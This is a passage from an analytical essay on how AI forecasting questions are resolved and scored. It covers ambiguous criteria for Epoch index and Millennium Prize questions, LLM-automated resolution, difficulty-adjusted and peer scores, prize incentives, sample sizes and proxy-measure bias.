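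Cancelling questions can bias a survey's overall results if it happens more often after one kind of outcome. For example, maintainers have little reason to keep running a benchmark that AI has almost mastered. If resolvers cancel questions about abandoned benchmarks, they will remove some of the cases where AI improved fastest, and people who expected slow progress will look more accurate than they were.

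Besides registering a fallback, organisers can publish the score under each possible ruling, as in the table, so readers can see whether annulling the question matters.

### When a measure changes its scale

Some sources remain available, but the meaning of their numbers changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 37 benchmarks into one score for each AI model. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies a question from AI Digest's survey for 2026. Traders choose between ranges of scores, and at one point they gave a 29% chance to 170–175 and 21% to 165–170. Most of the ranges are five points wide, so even a small change in the index's scale could change which one wins.

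Under the criteria, the resolver uses the official scores at the end of the year if Epoch AI revises its method, rescales the scores or changes the benchmarks. But if the scores "change their meaning", the resolver may adjust them to be comparable with the old ones or declare the question ambiguous.

A linear rescaling is easy to reverse. Suppose it changes one model's score from 140 to 70 and another's from 150 to 90. Each new score is then twice the old score minus 210, so a new model that scores 120 would have scored 165 on the old scale.

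If Epoch AI replaced some of the benchmarks, there might be no exact formula for converting between old and new scores, because some models would gain more than others. The resolver could estimate a formula from models that have both scores, but the estimate might be uncertain by more than the width of a range.

The two clauses also overlap. Rescaling gives the same model a different number, which one resolver could treat as a routine revision and another as a change of meaning. In the example above, the first resolver would use 120 and choose the range below 155, while the second would convert it to 165 and choose 165–170. A clearer rule would require the resolver to convert the scores if enough models appear on both scales to do so, and to annul the question otherwise. The current criteria leave the choice to Eli Lifland, whom they name as the final judge. Lifland can also decide whether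 to count a model released in 2026 but tested after the end of the year.

### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem?

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Only one had been solved by 2025, when LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of these problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040.

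Murphy and colleagues list these criteria:

- There must be "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found", either by AI or by people who "testify to substantial AI assistance".
- Assistance is substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians who specialise in the problem's field agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".
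- If there are no credible reports, the answer is no.

AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that a group of 10,000 AI agents worked on it and that the result was formally checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an AI tool (Forshaw, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, 2026).

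The mathematics is settled, but LEAP's question also depends on who found the solution, what CMI has reported and when.

The Navier–Stokes proof more easily fits the criteria for who found the solution. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its AI system produced the proof. However, staff guided the work by assigning versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moving agents over from other problems and using another AI tool to share useful ideas between groups. If the resolver decided that this made the proof a joint effort, the five mathematicians would have to vote.

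They would probably have to vote on the Riemann proof too, since a person announced it and described using AI. The hardest part would be deciding whether the work "could not have been produced without the AI", because the criteria set no time limit. A mathematician who thinks people would have found a proof by 2080 could reasonably vote either way.

The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI)'s *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after the proof, says that the problem "has apparently been settled". CMI's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, is more cautious and refers to "claims" that it has been settled. The update calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but says that it will be arduous for humans to understand the proof rigorously. A lenient resolver could accept "apparently been settled" as a report of a solution,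 while a stricter one would wait until CMI says so without qualification.

Mayland sets a higher bar. He reads "solved" as meaning that CMI has accepted the solution under its prize rules, which have three main conditions:

- A qualifying outlet, normally a respected refereed mathematics journal, has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since publication.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.

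On this reading, a solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The full process could take much longer than two years. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) first decides whether a generally accepted solution deserves detailed study, then appoints a committee of at least three people to examine it. Mayland notes that seven years passed between the publication of the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, and CMI's announcement that it had met the prize conditions.

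The two-year wait may not have begun. OpenAI released its proof itself, and Alpöge posted the Riemann proof on a personal website in a formal programming language, not as a research paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). CMI can relax its requirements for the outlet if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, but in its December update it defends the "unhurried" process. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize, so it may feel little urgency to publish the proof in a journal.

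However, these rules are for awarding a prize, while LEAP's criteria require only a credible report. CMI could confirm that a solution exists years before it pays anyone. It could also accept a proof as correct but make no award, which its rules allow if it cannot decide who deserves the credit.

LEAP asked whether AI will solve a problem by each date, but did not say whether CMI's report must also appear by then. If CMI confirms in 2029 that an AI system solved Navier–Stokes in 2026, the answer for 2027 could be no, because CMI had not yet reported it, or yes, because AI had already solved the problem.

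The table shows how the answers depend on the reading, assuming the resolver accepts that AI solved at least one problem or gave substantial help.

| Reading | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMI's cautious statements are enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CMI must clearly report a solution by the deadline | Undecided | Undecided | Very likely yes |
| CMI must accept a solution under its prize rules by the deadline | No | Possible if a journal publishes a proof by the end of 2028 | Likely yes |
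| CMI must accept a solution under its prize rules, but can do so later | Likely yes, but not known for years | Likely yes | Likely yes |

The second reading seems closest to the text. The criteria require a report, not a prize, but "apparently" is weaker than saying that someone has found a solution. On that reading, the question was still open in early December 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute could prevent an argument by announcing its interpretation before CMI says anything more.

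The choice has a large effect on scores. Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.0004 if the answer is no and 0.96 if it is yes. The choice also affects what we can learn from the forecasts about people's views of AI. For 2030, the median expert gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%, about half of Mayland's 40%. They may have doubted that AI could solve the problems, or they may have expected a solution but thought CMI would take too long. Mayland warns that with a poorly defined question "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions", and suggests that CMI's rules may have lowered the forecasts.

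Other organisers have asked about the same achievement with different rules. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to be "operating independently" and its solution to be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. It doesn't require a two-year wait, but a resolver might decide that OpenAI's staff guided the agents too much for them to count as independent.

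Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* explicitly allows people to prompt the AI. It accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted CMI submission". The second is impossible because the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) does not take submissions. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2027, the Manifold question could resolve yes that year, the Metaculus question could resolve either way, and the LEAP question could remain open pending a decision from CMI.

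### Who decides on forecasting sites

On Metaculus, staff and moderators resolve questions. On Manifold, the person who created a market usually resolves it, though moderators can overrule them. Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and if others dispute the outcome, owners of UMA's digital tokens can vote on the answer.

Each system has a weakness. Metaculus users depend on the judgement of a small team, and the creator of a Manifold market may have strong opinions about the subject. UMA voters may have bet on the outcome, and those with more tokens have more votes.

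In the 2025 argument on Manifold about FrontierMath, some traders expected OpenAI's own figure to count and others expected Epoch AI's, so they were effectively betting on different numbers. If the two figures had still been several points apart at the end of the year, the resolver's choice between them could have decided who won.

Disputes can also end without an answer. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus, was disappointed that a 2025 question about an AI Starbucks order was annulled. The reader concluded that the hardest part of forecasting is writing a question with all the necessary exceptions.

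Questions can be vaguely worded even when large sums of money depend on them. A $345 million Polymarket bet on a peace deal with Iran got stuck over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Words such as "independently" and "substantial" could cause the same trouble in questions about AI.

### Questions that language models write and resolve

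Resolving questions by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried to automate it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models with web access to write questions and resolve them.

The researchers started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, plus notes on the future revenue of large US companies. For each one, an AI agent suggested between one and seven rough questions, and another agent added precise resolution criteria. This produced 14,073 questions. Other agents then rated each question on its quality, its ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 questions, about 11% of the total, with deadlines between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

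In January 2026, three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question separately. One had different instructions from the other two. The three agents disagreed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent, based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled five.

To check the system's answers, Bosse and colleagues paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. Four of the answers were wrong. The system resolved one question as yes that should have been no, one as no that should have been yes, and two that should have been annulled. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

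The system was much worse at recognising when to annul. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and the system had caught only one of them. In all three cases, the required data was unavailable, once because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection and twice because the named source did not publish it. The system annulled five of the full 1,499 questions, but if the sample is typical, about 45 needed annulling. The Opus agent made all five annulments. The Gemini agents alone would have made none, because they tended to rely on search result snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

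Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that their questions were at least as good, because the 95% interval for their estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate. Their questions also lasted three months at most, whereas many Metaculus questions run for years, which gives sources more time to change or disappear.

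In a separate check, which was less favourable, expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and accepted 112. They called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Some flawed questions may still get a clear answer by luck, for instance if no event comes close to the disputed wording.

Even a few wrong resolutions can noticeably change a score. A forecaster who gives 90% to the correct answer every time should have a mean Brier score of 0.01. If the resolver gets two questions in 100 wrong, the mean rises to 0.026. That increase of 0.016 is about as large as the gap between the two best forecasting models in the study, which scored 0.134 and 0.149. The comparison between those models is more reliable than either score, though, because the same wrong resolutions usually raise both scores.

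The error rate could be higher for questions about AI. None of the study's 12 topics was AI, and the researchers had already filtered out any question that their agents found ambiguous. Many AI questions depend on disputed terms or undocumented events. For example, Cotra's two AI judges disagreed on whether an AI system had organised a child's birthday party.

People could limit their checks to the questions on which the agents disagree. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking the 131 disputed ones would take about 28 hours, compared with about 325 for the full set. But agents based on the same model can make the same mistake. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent on at least 100. If questions are resolved by agreement between agents, a person should therefore also check a random sample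 of the unanimous answers, especially for questions that needed annulling.

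## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions, or only a few

Forecasters can protect their average Brier score by avoiding hard questions. Suppose someone has an average of 0.09 and thinks the next event has a 40% chance. An honest forecast scores 0.16 if the event doesn't happen and 0.36 if it does, so answering makes their average worse either way. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove more generally that any forecast between b and 1 − b will worsen an average of b², whatever the outcome. In this example, that range is 30% to 70%.

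Average scores can mislead even when nobody is gaming them. One person may forecast whether AI companies will release a product next month, and another when AI will solve a famous mathematical problem. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a mean Brier score depends on which events a person chose to forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) compared several forecasting methods and found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. Neither the question nor the method explained another 35%.

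### Answering late

People who answer later usually know more. In the AI Digest survey, for example, respondents who answered after the o3 announcement came about 20 points closer to the FrontierMath result.

*Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with data on 9,694 forecasters from a four-year geopolitical tournament. Researchers had usually averaged each person's errors from the day of their first forecast, so anyone who waited for more news could get a better score. Some researchers instead fill in the group's average forecast for the days a person missed. Latecomers still benefit, because the group's average also tends to improve over time.

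Schuler and colleagues recommend giving more weight to later errors, because a mistake made when good information is available shows less foresight. This weighting may suit tournaments in which people update their forecasts often, but it seems a poor fit for AI forecasts that people want as early warnings, because it gives the least weight to early accuracy.

According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the question's whole scheduled duration. The score is zero for any time before their first forecast and for any time remaining if the question resolves early.

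Without that last rule, forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a question asks whether AI will reach a milestone within two months, and the chance is 20% in each month if it hasn't happened yet. The honest forecast in the first month is 36%. But if the scorer averages Brier scores only over the months before the question resolves, a forecaster can expect the best score by submitting 47%, because the first month's forecast makes up the whole score if the milestone arrives that month and only half of it otherwise.

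### Making scores comparable

In this invented example, Ana and Ben each answered three of four questions. Brier scores are in brackets.

| Question | Outcome | Market price | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 5% (0.0025) | 10% (0.01) | – |
| 2 | No | 10% (0.01) | 20% (0.04) | 10% (0.01) |
| 3 | Yes | 40% (0.36) | 30% (0.49) | 50% (0.25) |
| 4 | Yes | 20% (0.64) | – | 40% (0.36) |

Ana has the better raw average, 0.180 against 0.207, but she skipped question 4, which surprised the market.

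The simplest remedy is to score only the questions that both people answered. On questions 2 and 3, Ben averages 0.130 and Ana 0.265. But this discards data. When Metaculus compared professional forecasters with forecasting programs in 2025, the programs had 348 questions, but only 93 were usable for the comparison. Metaculus used the other 255 to choose the ten best programs. This was sensible, since choosing a team and testing it on the same questions would have made the team look more accurate than it was.

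Another method standardises scores within each question. The scorer subtracts the mean score of everyone who answered, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the market price counts as a third forecaster, Ana averages +1.22 and Ben −0.97, where lower is better.

Standardising stops hard questions from dominating the results, but it can reduce their influence too much. The gap between Ana's and Ben's Brier scores is eight times as large on question 3 as on question 2, but only 15% larger after standardising.

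Dividing by the spread also makes the score improper. The spread usually depends on whether the event happens, so errors count for more under one outcome than the other. Witkowski and colleagues describe the same flaw in dividing by the sum of everyone's scores, which leads people to move their forecasts towards the less likely outcome. Subtracting other people's scores keeps the score proper, because a forecaster's own report does not change those scores.

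Metaculus' peer score relies on subtraction. It compares a forecaster's log score with the average of everyone else's:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p for all other forecasters),

where p is the probability each person gave to what happened. On question 3, Ana gets 100 × (ln 0.3 − (ln 0.5 + ln 0.4) / 2) = −39.9. Ben gets +36.7 and the market +3.2. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Over all the questions they answered, Ana totals −57 and Ben +112.

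However, the same forecasts earn a lower peer score against strong rivals than against weak ones, so a 10 in one tournament may be more impressive than a 20 in another.

### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench is a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, but its scoring method works for people too. At first it avoided the problem of different questions by requiring every AI system to answer the same set. It filled in missing answers with the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets and with 50% on the rest (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*).

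That method stopped working as new systems joined and answered newer questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a difficulty adjustment, a correction to scores for how hard each question was:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions.

For questions taken from prediction markets, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. The average difficulty in the example is 0.253, so Ana's adjusted average is 0.180 − 0.124 + 0.253 = 0.309, and Ben's is 0.207 − 0.337 + 0.253 = 0.123. Someone who had copied the market would score 0.253, so Ben did better than the market and Ana did worse.

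Many questions have no market price. ForecastBench also asks whether economic statistics, share prices and similar figures will rise, and for these it estimates difficulty from the scores themselves. The model is

score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + unexplained remainder.

The computer estimates each question's difficulty, adjusting for the skill of the people who answered it, then estimates each person's skill, adjusting for the difficulty of their questions. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. A question that only one person answered provides no information about their skill, because a good score could mean either that the question was easy or that the person was good. If Ana and Ben were the only forecasters, this method would just compare them on questions 2 and 3. Other forecasters make it more informative by linking people who answered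 few or none of the same questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, reports that the institute tested several scoring methods on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. The ranking by adjusted Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

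Dominus also found that the market adjustment is slightly too strong. When the market's Brier score on a question is 0.3 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.2 higher. Subtracting the market's full score therefore makes forecasters look better than they should if they answered questions where the market scored badly. For the superforecasters on ForecastBench, correcting this would change the average by only 0.0006.

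Published scores can also change when no forecast has. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, but according to Dominus, their index on market questions fell from 80.3 to about 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the average difficulty that the formula adds back rose by 37%. Scores published in April and August are therefore not comparable.

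The Forecasting Research Institute first described the index as strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it is just absolute error with the scale reversed. The institute agreed and published a correction, adding that the ranking was unaffected.

### Whether scores from different tournaments are comparable

MacKay argues that "there is no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments" when the events and their frequencies differ. In his example, always forecasting the local frequency of rain gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. Dividing each forecaster's score by the local figure doesn't make the scores comparable. An error of 10 percentage points from the true probability adds 0.01 to the expected score in both places, but after the division it adds 0.04 in the wet place and 0.11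 in the dry one, almost three times as much.

ForecastBench's adjustment avoids this distortion because it subtracts instead of dividing, but it requires the market or the linking forecasters to be equally good on both sets of questions. If one tournament's market has many expert traders and the other's has a handful of amateurs, beating the market by 0.02 doesn't show the same skill in both.

The forecasters being compared may also have few or no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that superforecasters and one of the leading AI systems shared none, so the comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same objection. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services.

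MacKay's conclusion therefore seems right for two tournaments with nothing in common, but too strong for two that share a reliable market or many of the same forecasters. Most AI forecasts lack such links. For example, the 2016 survey of AI researchers and the AI Digest survey share neither a market price nor a group of forecasters.

### What rankings and prizes reward

A fair score can still encourage dishonest forecasts if people care mainly about their rank. A single prize for the best score rewards gambling, as in the case of the two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. Other ranking systems create different incentives:

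- Ranking by average score rewards people who answer a few questions and get lucky. In Metaculus' 2025 tournament, some programs had averages good enough for the top five but had answered too few questions to rank near the top.
- Ranking by total score, which Metaculus uses to avoid that problem, rewards answering everything. Sempere and Lawsen prove that under a relative Brier score, people with no knowledge of a question do better to copy the community's average than to skip it. Copied forecasts then make the community's average slower to respond to news.
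- Any score relative to other people discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. It even rewards someone who opens fake accounts and fills them with bad forecasts.

Metaculus hides the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions so that forecasters can't copy it. Rewarding persuasive reasoning, as the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did, gives forecasters a reason to share information.

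Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, to encourage people to answer early and often, and pays nothing for a negative total. It says this rule is "essentially proper" with enough independent questions. With few questions, squaring rewards risk. A forecaster who is sure of a total of 100 earns 10,000 shares of the prize money, while one with an even chance of 50 or 150 has the same expected total but earns 12,500 shares on average.

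MacKay suggests making everyone submit all their forecasts in advance, so that people near the top cannot change their strategy in the last few rounds. This would not have stopped the basketball forecaster who modelled rival entries before the contest began.

The lottery that Witkowski and colleagues designed does make honesty the best strategy. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

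(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. If the forecasters who believe 80% and 90% both answer honestly and the event happens, their chances of the prize are 48.5% and 51.5%. If it doesn't happen, they are 58.5% and 41.5%. Luck therefore matters far more than skill when there is only one event.

For several events, the researchers propose running a separate lottery for each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this method guarantees honesty only if learning the result of one event would not change anyone's forecast of another. AI questions rarely meet that condition, since a surprising result on one benchmark changes what people expect on others.

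Organisers could instead pay every forecaster in proportion to a proper score, but they tend to prefer one large prize because it attracts publicity and is easier to pay.

### How many questions it takes

Even with identical questions and honest answers, the better forecaster often loses. Suppose every event has a true chance of 70%, and one person always says 70% while another always says 60%. The more accurate forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when an event happens (0.09 against 0.16) and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't (0.49 against 0.36). The average advantage is

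0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The standard deviation of this difference on a single question is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, nine times the advantage of 0.01. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.092 / √n. The advantage equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when n is about 340.

Even with 340 questions, the observed gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The comparison would need about 680 questions to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold. With only 38, the less accurate forecaster would come out ahead nearly a quarter of the time.

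MacKay gives a rule of thumb for two people whose forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points. Over 100 questions, their average Brier scores should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes that one is better. MacKay won a forecasting tournament on 64 football matches by 0.002, and concludes that this was probably luck.

These figures are for independent questions, and AI questions tend to move together. If a new training method makes models much better at reasoning, scores may rise on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks at once. When the differences between two people's scores have an average correlation of r, n questions contain about as much information as

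n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, 38 questions are worth 38 / 12.1, or about three. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1 / 0.3, or 3.3.

The correlation depends on how the forecasters disagree. If one expects faster AI progress than the other on every question, a single surprise about the speed of progress favours the same person on all of them. If each expects faster progress on about half the questions, much of the effect cancels out. A contest between an AI optimist and a sceptic is therefore among the hardest to settle with benchmark questions from a single year. Spreading the questions over several years and different kinds of outcome would help more than adding similar ones. Metaculus gives closely related questions less weight in its tournaments, which stops one surprise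 from counting many times but doesn't add any evidence.

People also check who is ahead as results come in, and repeated checks make them more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. Choe and Ramdas (2021) address this in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* with a confidence sequence, a series of ranges for the average difference in scores so far. The stated confidence applies to the whole series, however often someone looks and whenever they stop. The method doesn't require assumptions about how the events or forecasts arise. The ranges are wider than an ordinary confidence interval calculated once on a date fixed in advance.

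### Accuracy in the 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts forecast the same AI developments years ahead, which is rare. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 169 participants.

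Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Three of the four questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

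| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, so if the results were independent, they would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four depend on how quickly AI systems improved after 2022. If the four results reflect a single surprise, the evidence is closer to one ratio between two and four.

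The climate questions also make it harder to credit the experts with better judgement. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A different mix of questions could therefore have changed which group did better overall.

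The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that the groups are equally skilled. A study with 38 questions, many of them related, could easily miss a real difference.

The choice of questions also affects the institute's finding that individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas. One formula predicted no change and the other extended the current trend. Both did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between superforecasters and experts. Even so, the median did not clearly beat the trend formula.

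### Testing Todd's ranking of AI forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts and ranked the groups that made them. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, experts had done better but were still too cautious, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

The best evidence for this ranking comes from LEAP, where superforecasters, experts and the public answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and reports these forecasts and results:

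| Question | Typical LEAP forecast | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) by end of 2026 | Well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
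| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2026 was at least 62 points too low, and most of the panel did worse. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was already at least 19 points too low more than three years before the deadline.

The FrontierMath forecasts also show how much a ranking can depend on the year being forecast. Todd was far off for 2026 but will be within three points for 2030, so someone who saw only the 2030 question would think Todd was an excellent forecaster of AI mathematics.

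Todd's claim that all three LEAP groups expected too little progress on these benchmarks is therefore based on questions that all three groups answered. The claim that superforecasters were more cautious than experts is also based on shared questions, and the same pattern appeared in the 2022 tournament, which used an earlier set of questions. But when LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, the median expert and the median superforecaster gave almost the same probability.

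Todd traces many of the misses to one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. If Todd is right, the benchmark questions mostly tested a single judgement about that trend, and they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

Assessing the forecasts in October, as Todd did, also makes it more likely that people will seem to have expected too little. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low as soon as the result passes it, but it usually can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that by July. Todd's own median of $225 billion for leading AI companies may turn out to be too high, but nobody could score it in October.

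The 2025 AI Digest survey had passed its deadline, and its results were less one-sided, with some benchmark forecasts too low and others too high. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. The underestimates were mainly about what AI can do and what companies earn from it.

Todd's other comparisons do not rest on shared questions:

- **Company leaders.** Todd relies on their public statements, which rarely have probabilities or resolution criteria, and a writer has to choose which ones to count. Leaders who had answered LEAP's questions might have looked better or worse.
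- **AI researchers.** Todd cites AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, which took place before LEAP existed. Its respondents were conference authors, while LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists. Their answers cannot show whether researchers are better forecasters than LEAP's panel.
- ***AI 2027*.** Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts because of the pace that the AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026. That estimate covers predictions that the scenario's authors chose, and nobody else forecast the same list.

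There is therefore fairly good evidence that superforecasters were more cautious about AI than experts were, and that this caution made their forecasts less accurate between 2022 and 2026. The evidence does not show where company leaders would rank. The Forecasting Research Institute could find out by inviting some of them to give probabilities on LEAP's monthly questions alongside the other participants.

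## What a proxy measure does to a score

Todd's ranking relies heavily on benchmark results. Benchmarks are proxy measures, so scores based on them favour whoever best predicted the benchmark results, even if someone else was right about what the benchmarks are meant to measure.

How much a proxy measure distorts a score depends on whether its error is random or systematic. *Random error* makes readings unpredictably too high or too low, as when bathroom scales wobble by a kilogram. *Systematic error* pushes readings in a predictable direction, as when scales always add two kilograms. Asking more questions reduces the effect of random error, because the high and low readings average out, but it doesn't reduce the effect of systematic error.

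### False yeses and false noes

Suppose organisers want to know which office jobs AI will be able to do for a year without help by the end of 2028. Year-long trials are expensive, so for each job they ask whether any company will be advertising a product that does it. This proxy can be wrong in two ways:

- AI cannot do the job, but a company advertises a product anyway. This false yes has probability a.
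- AI can do the job, but no company advertises a product. This false no has probability b.

A forecaster believes that AI will be able to do a particular job with probability p. The proxy will read yes if AI can do the job and a company advertises it, which has probability p(1 − b), or if AI can't and a company advertises it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)a. The total is

r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

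A proper scoring rule rewards predicting the resolver's record, so the best report is r, not p.

Suppose the true chance that AI can do the job is 20%. Companies advertise 40% of the products that don't work (a = 0.4) and all of those that do (b = 0). The proxy then reads yes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. These are the expected Brier scores of three forecasts:

| Forecast | Scored on the proxy | Scored on the target |
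|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.352 | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 52% | 0.2496 | 0.262 |

The forecaster who said 20% was exactly right about the target but scores worse than someone who said 50% and may have known nothing about the subject. Adding more questions only makes this wrong ranking look more reliable. After about 35 independent questions like this one, the 50% forecaster should be ahead by two standard errors.

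*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) reaches the same conclusion about forecasts of physical events such as tornadoes. It adds that scores vary with the quality of the observations, which can hide a real change in forecasters' performance.

A flawed proxy reverses the ranking of two forecasts only if their midpoint lies between p and r, because the forecast closer to the probability of the recorded outcome has the better expected Brier score. The midpoint of 20% and 50% is 35%, which lies between p (20%) and r (52%), so the ranking reverses. If the second forecaster had said 90%, the midpoint would have been 55%, and the 20% forecast would have had the better expected score on the proxy too.

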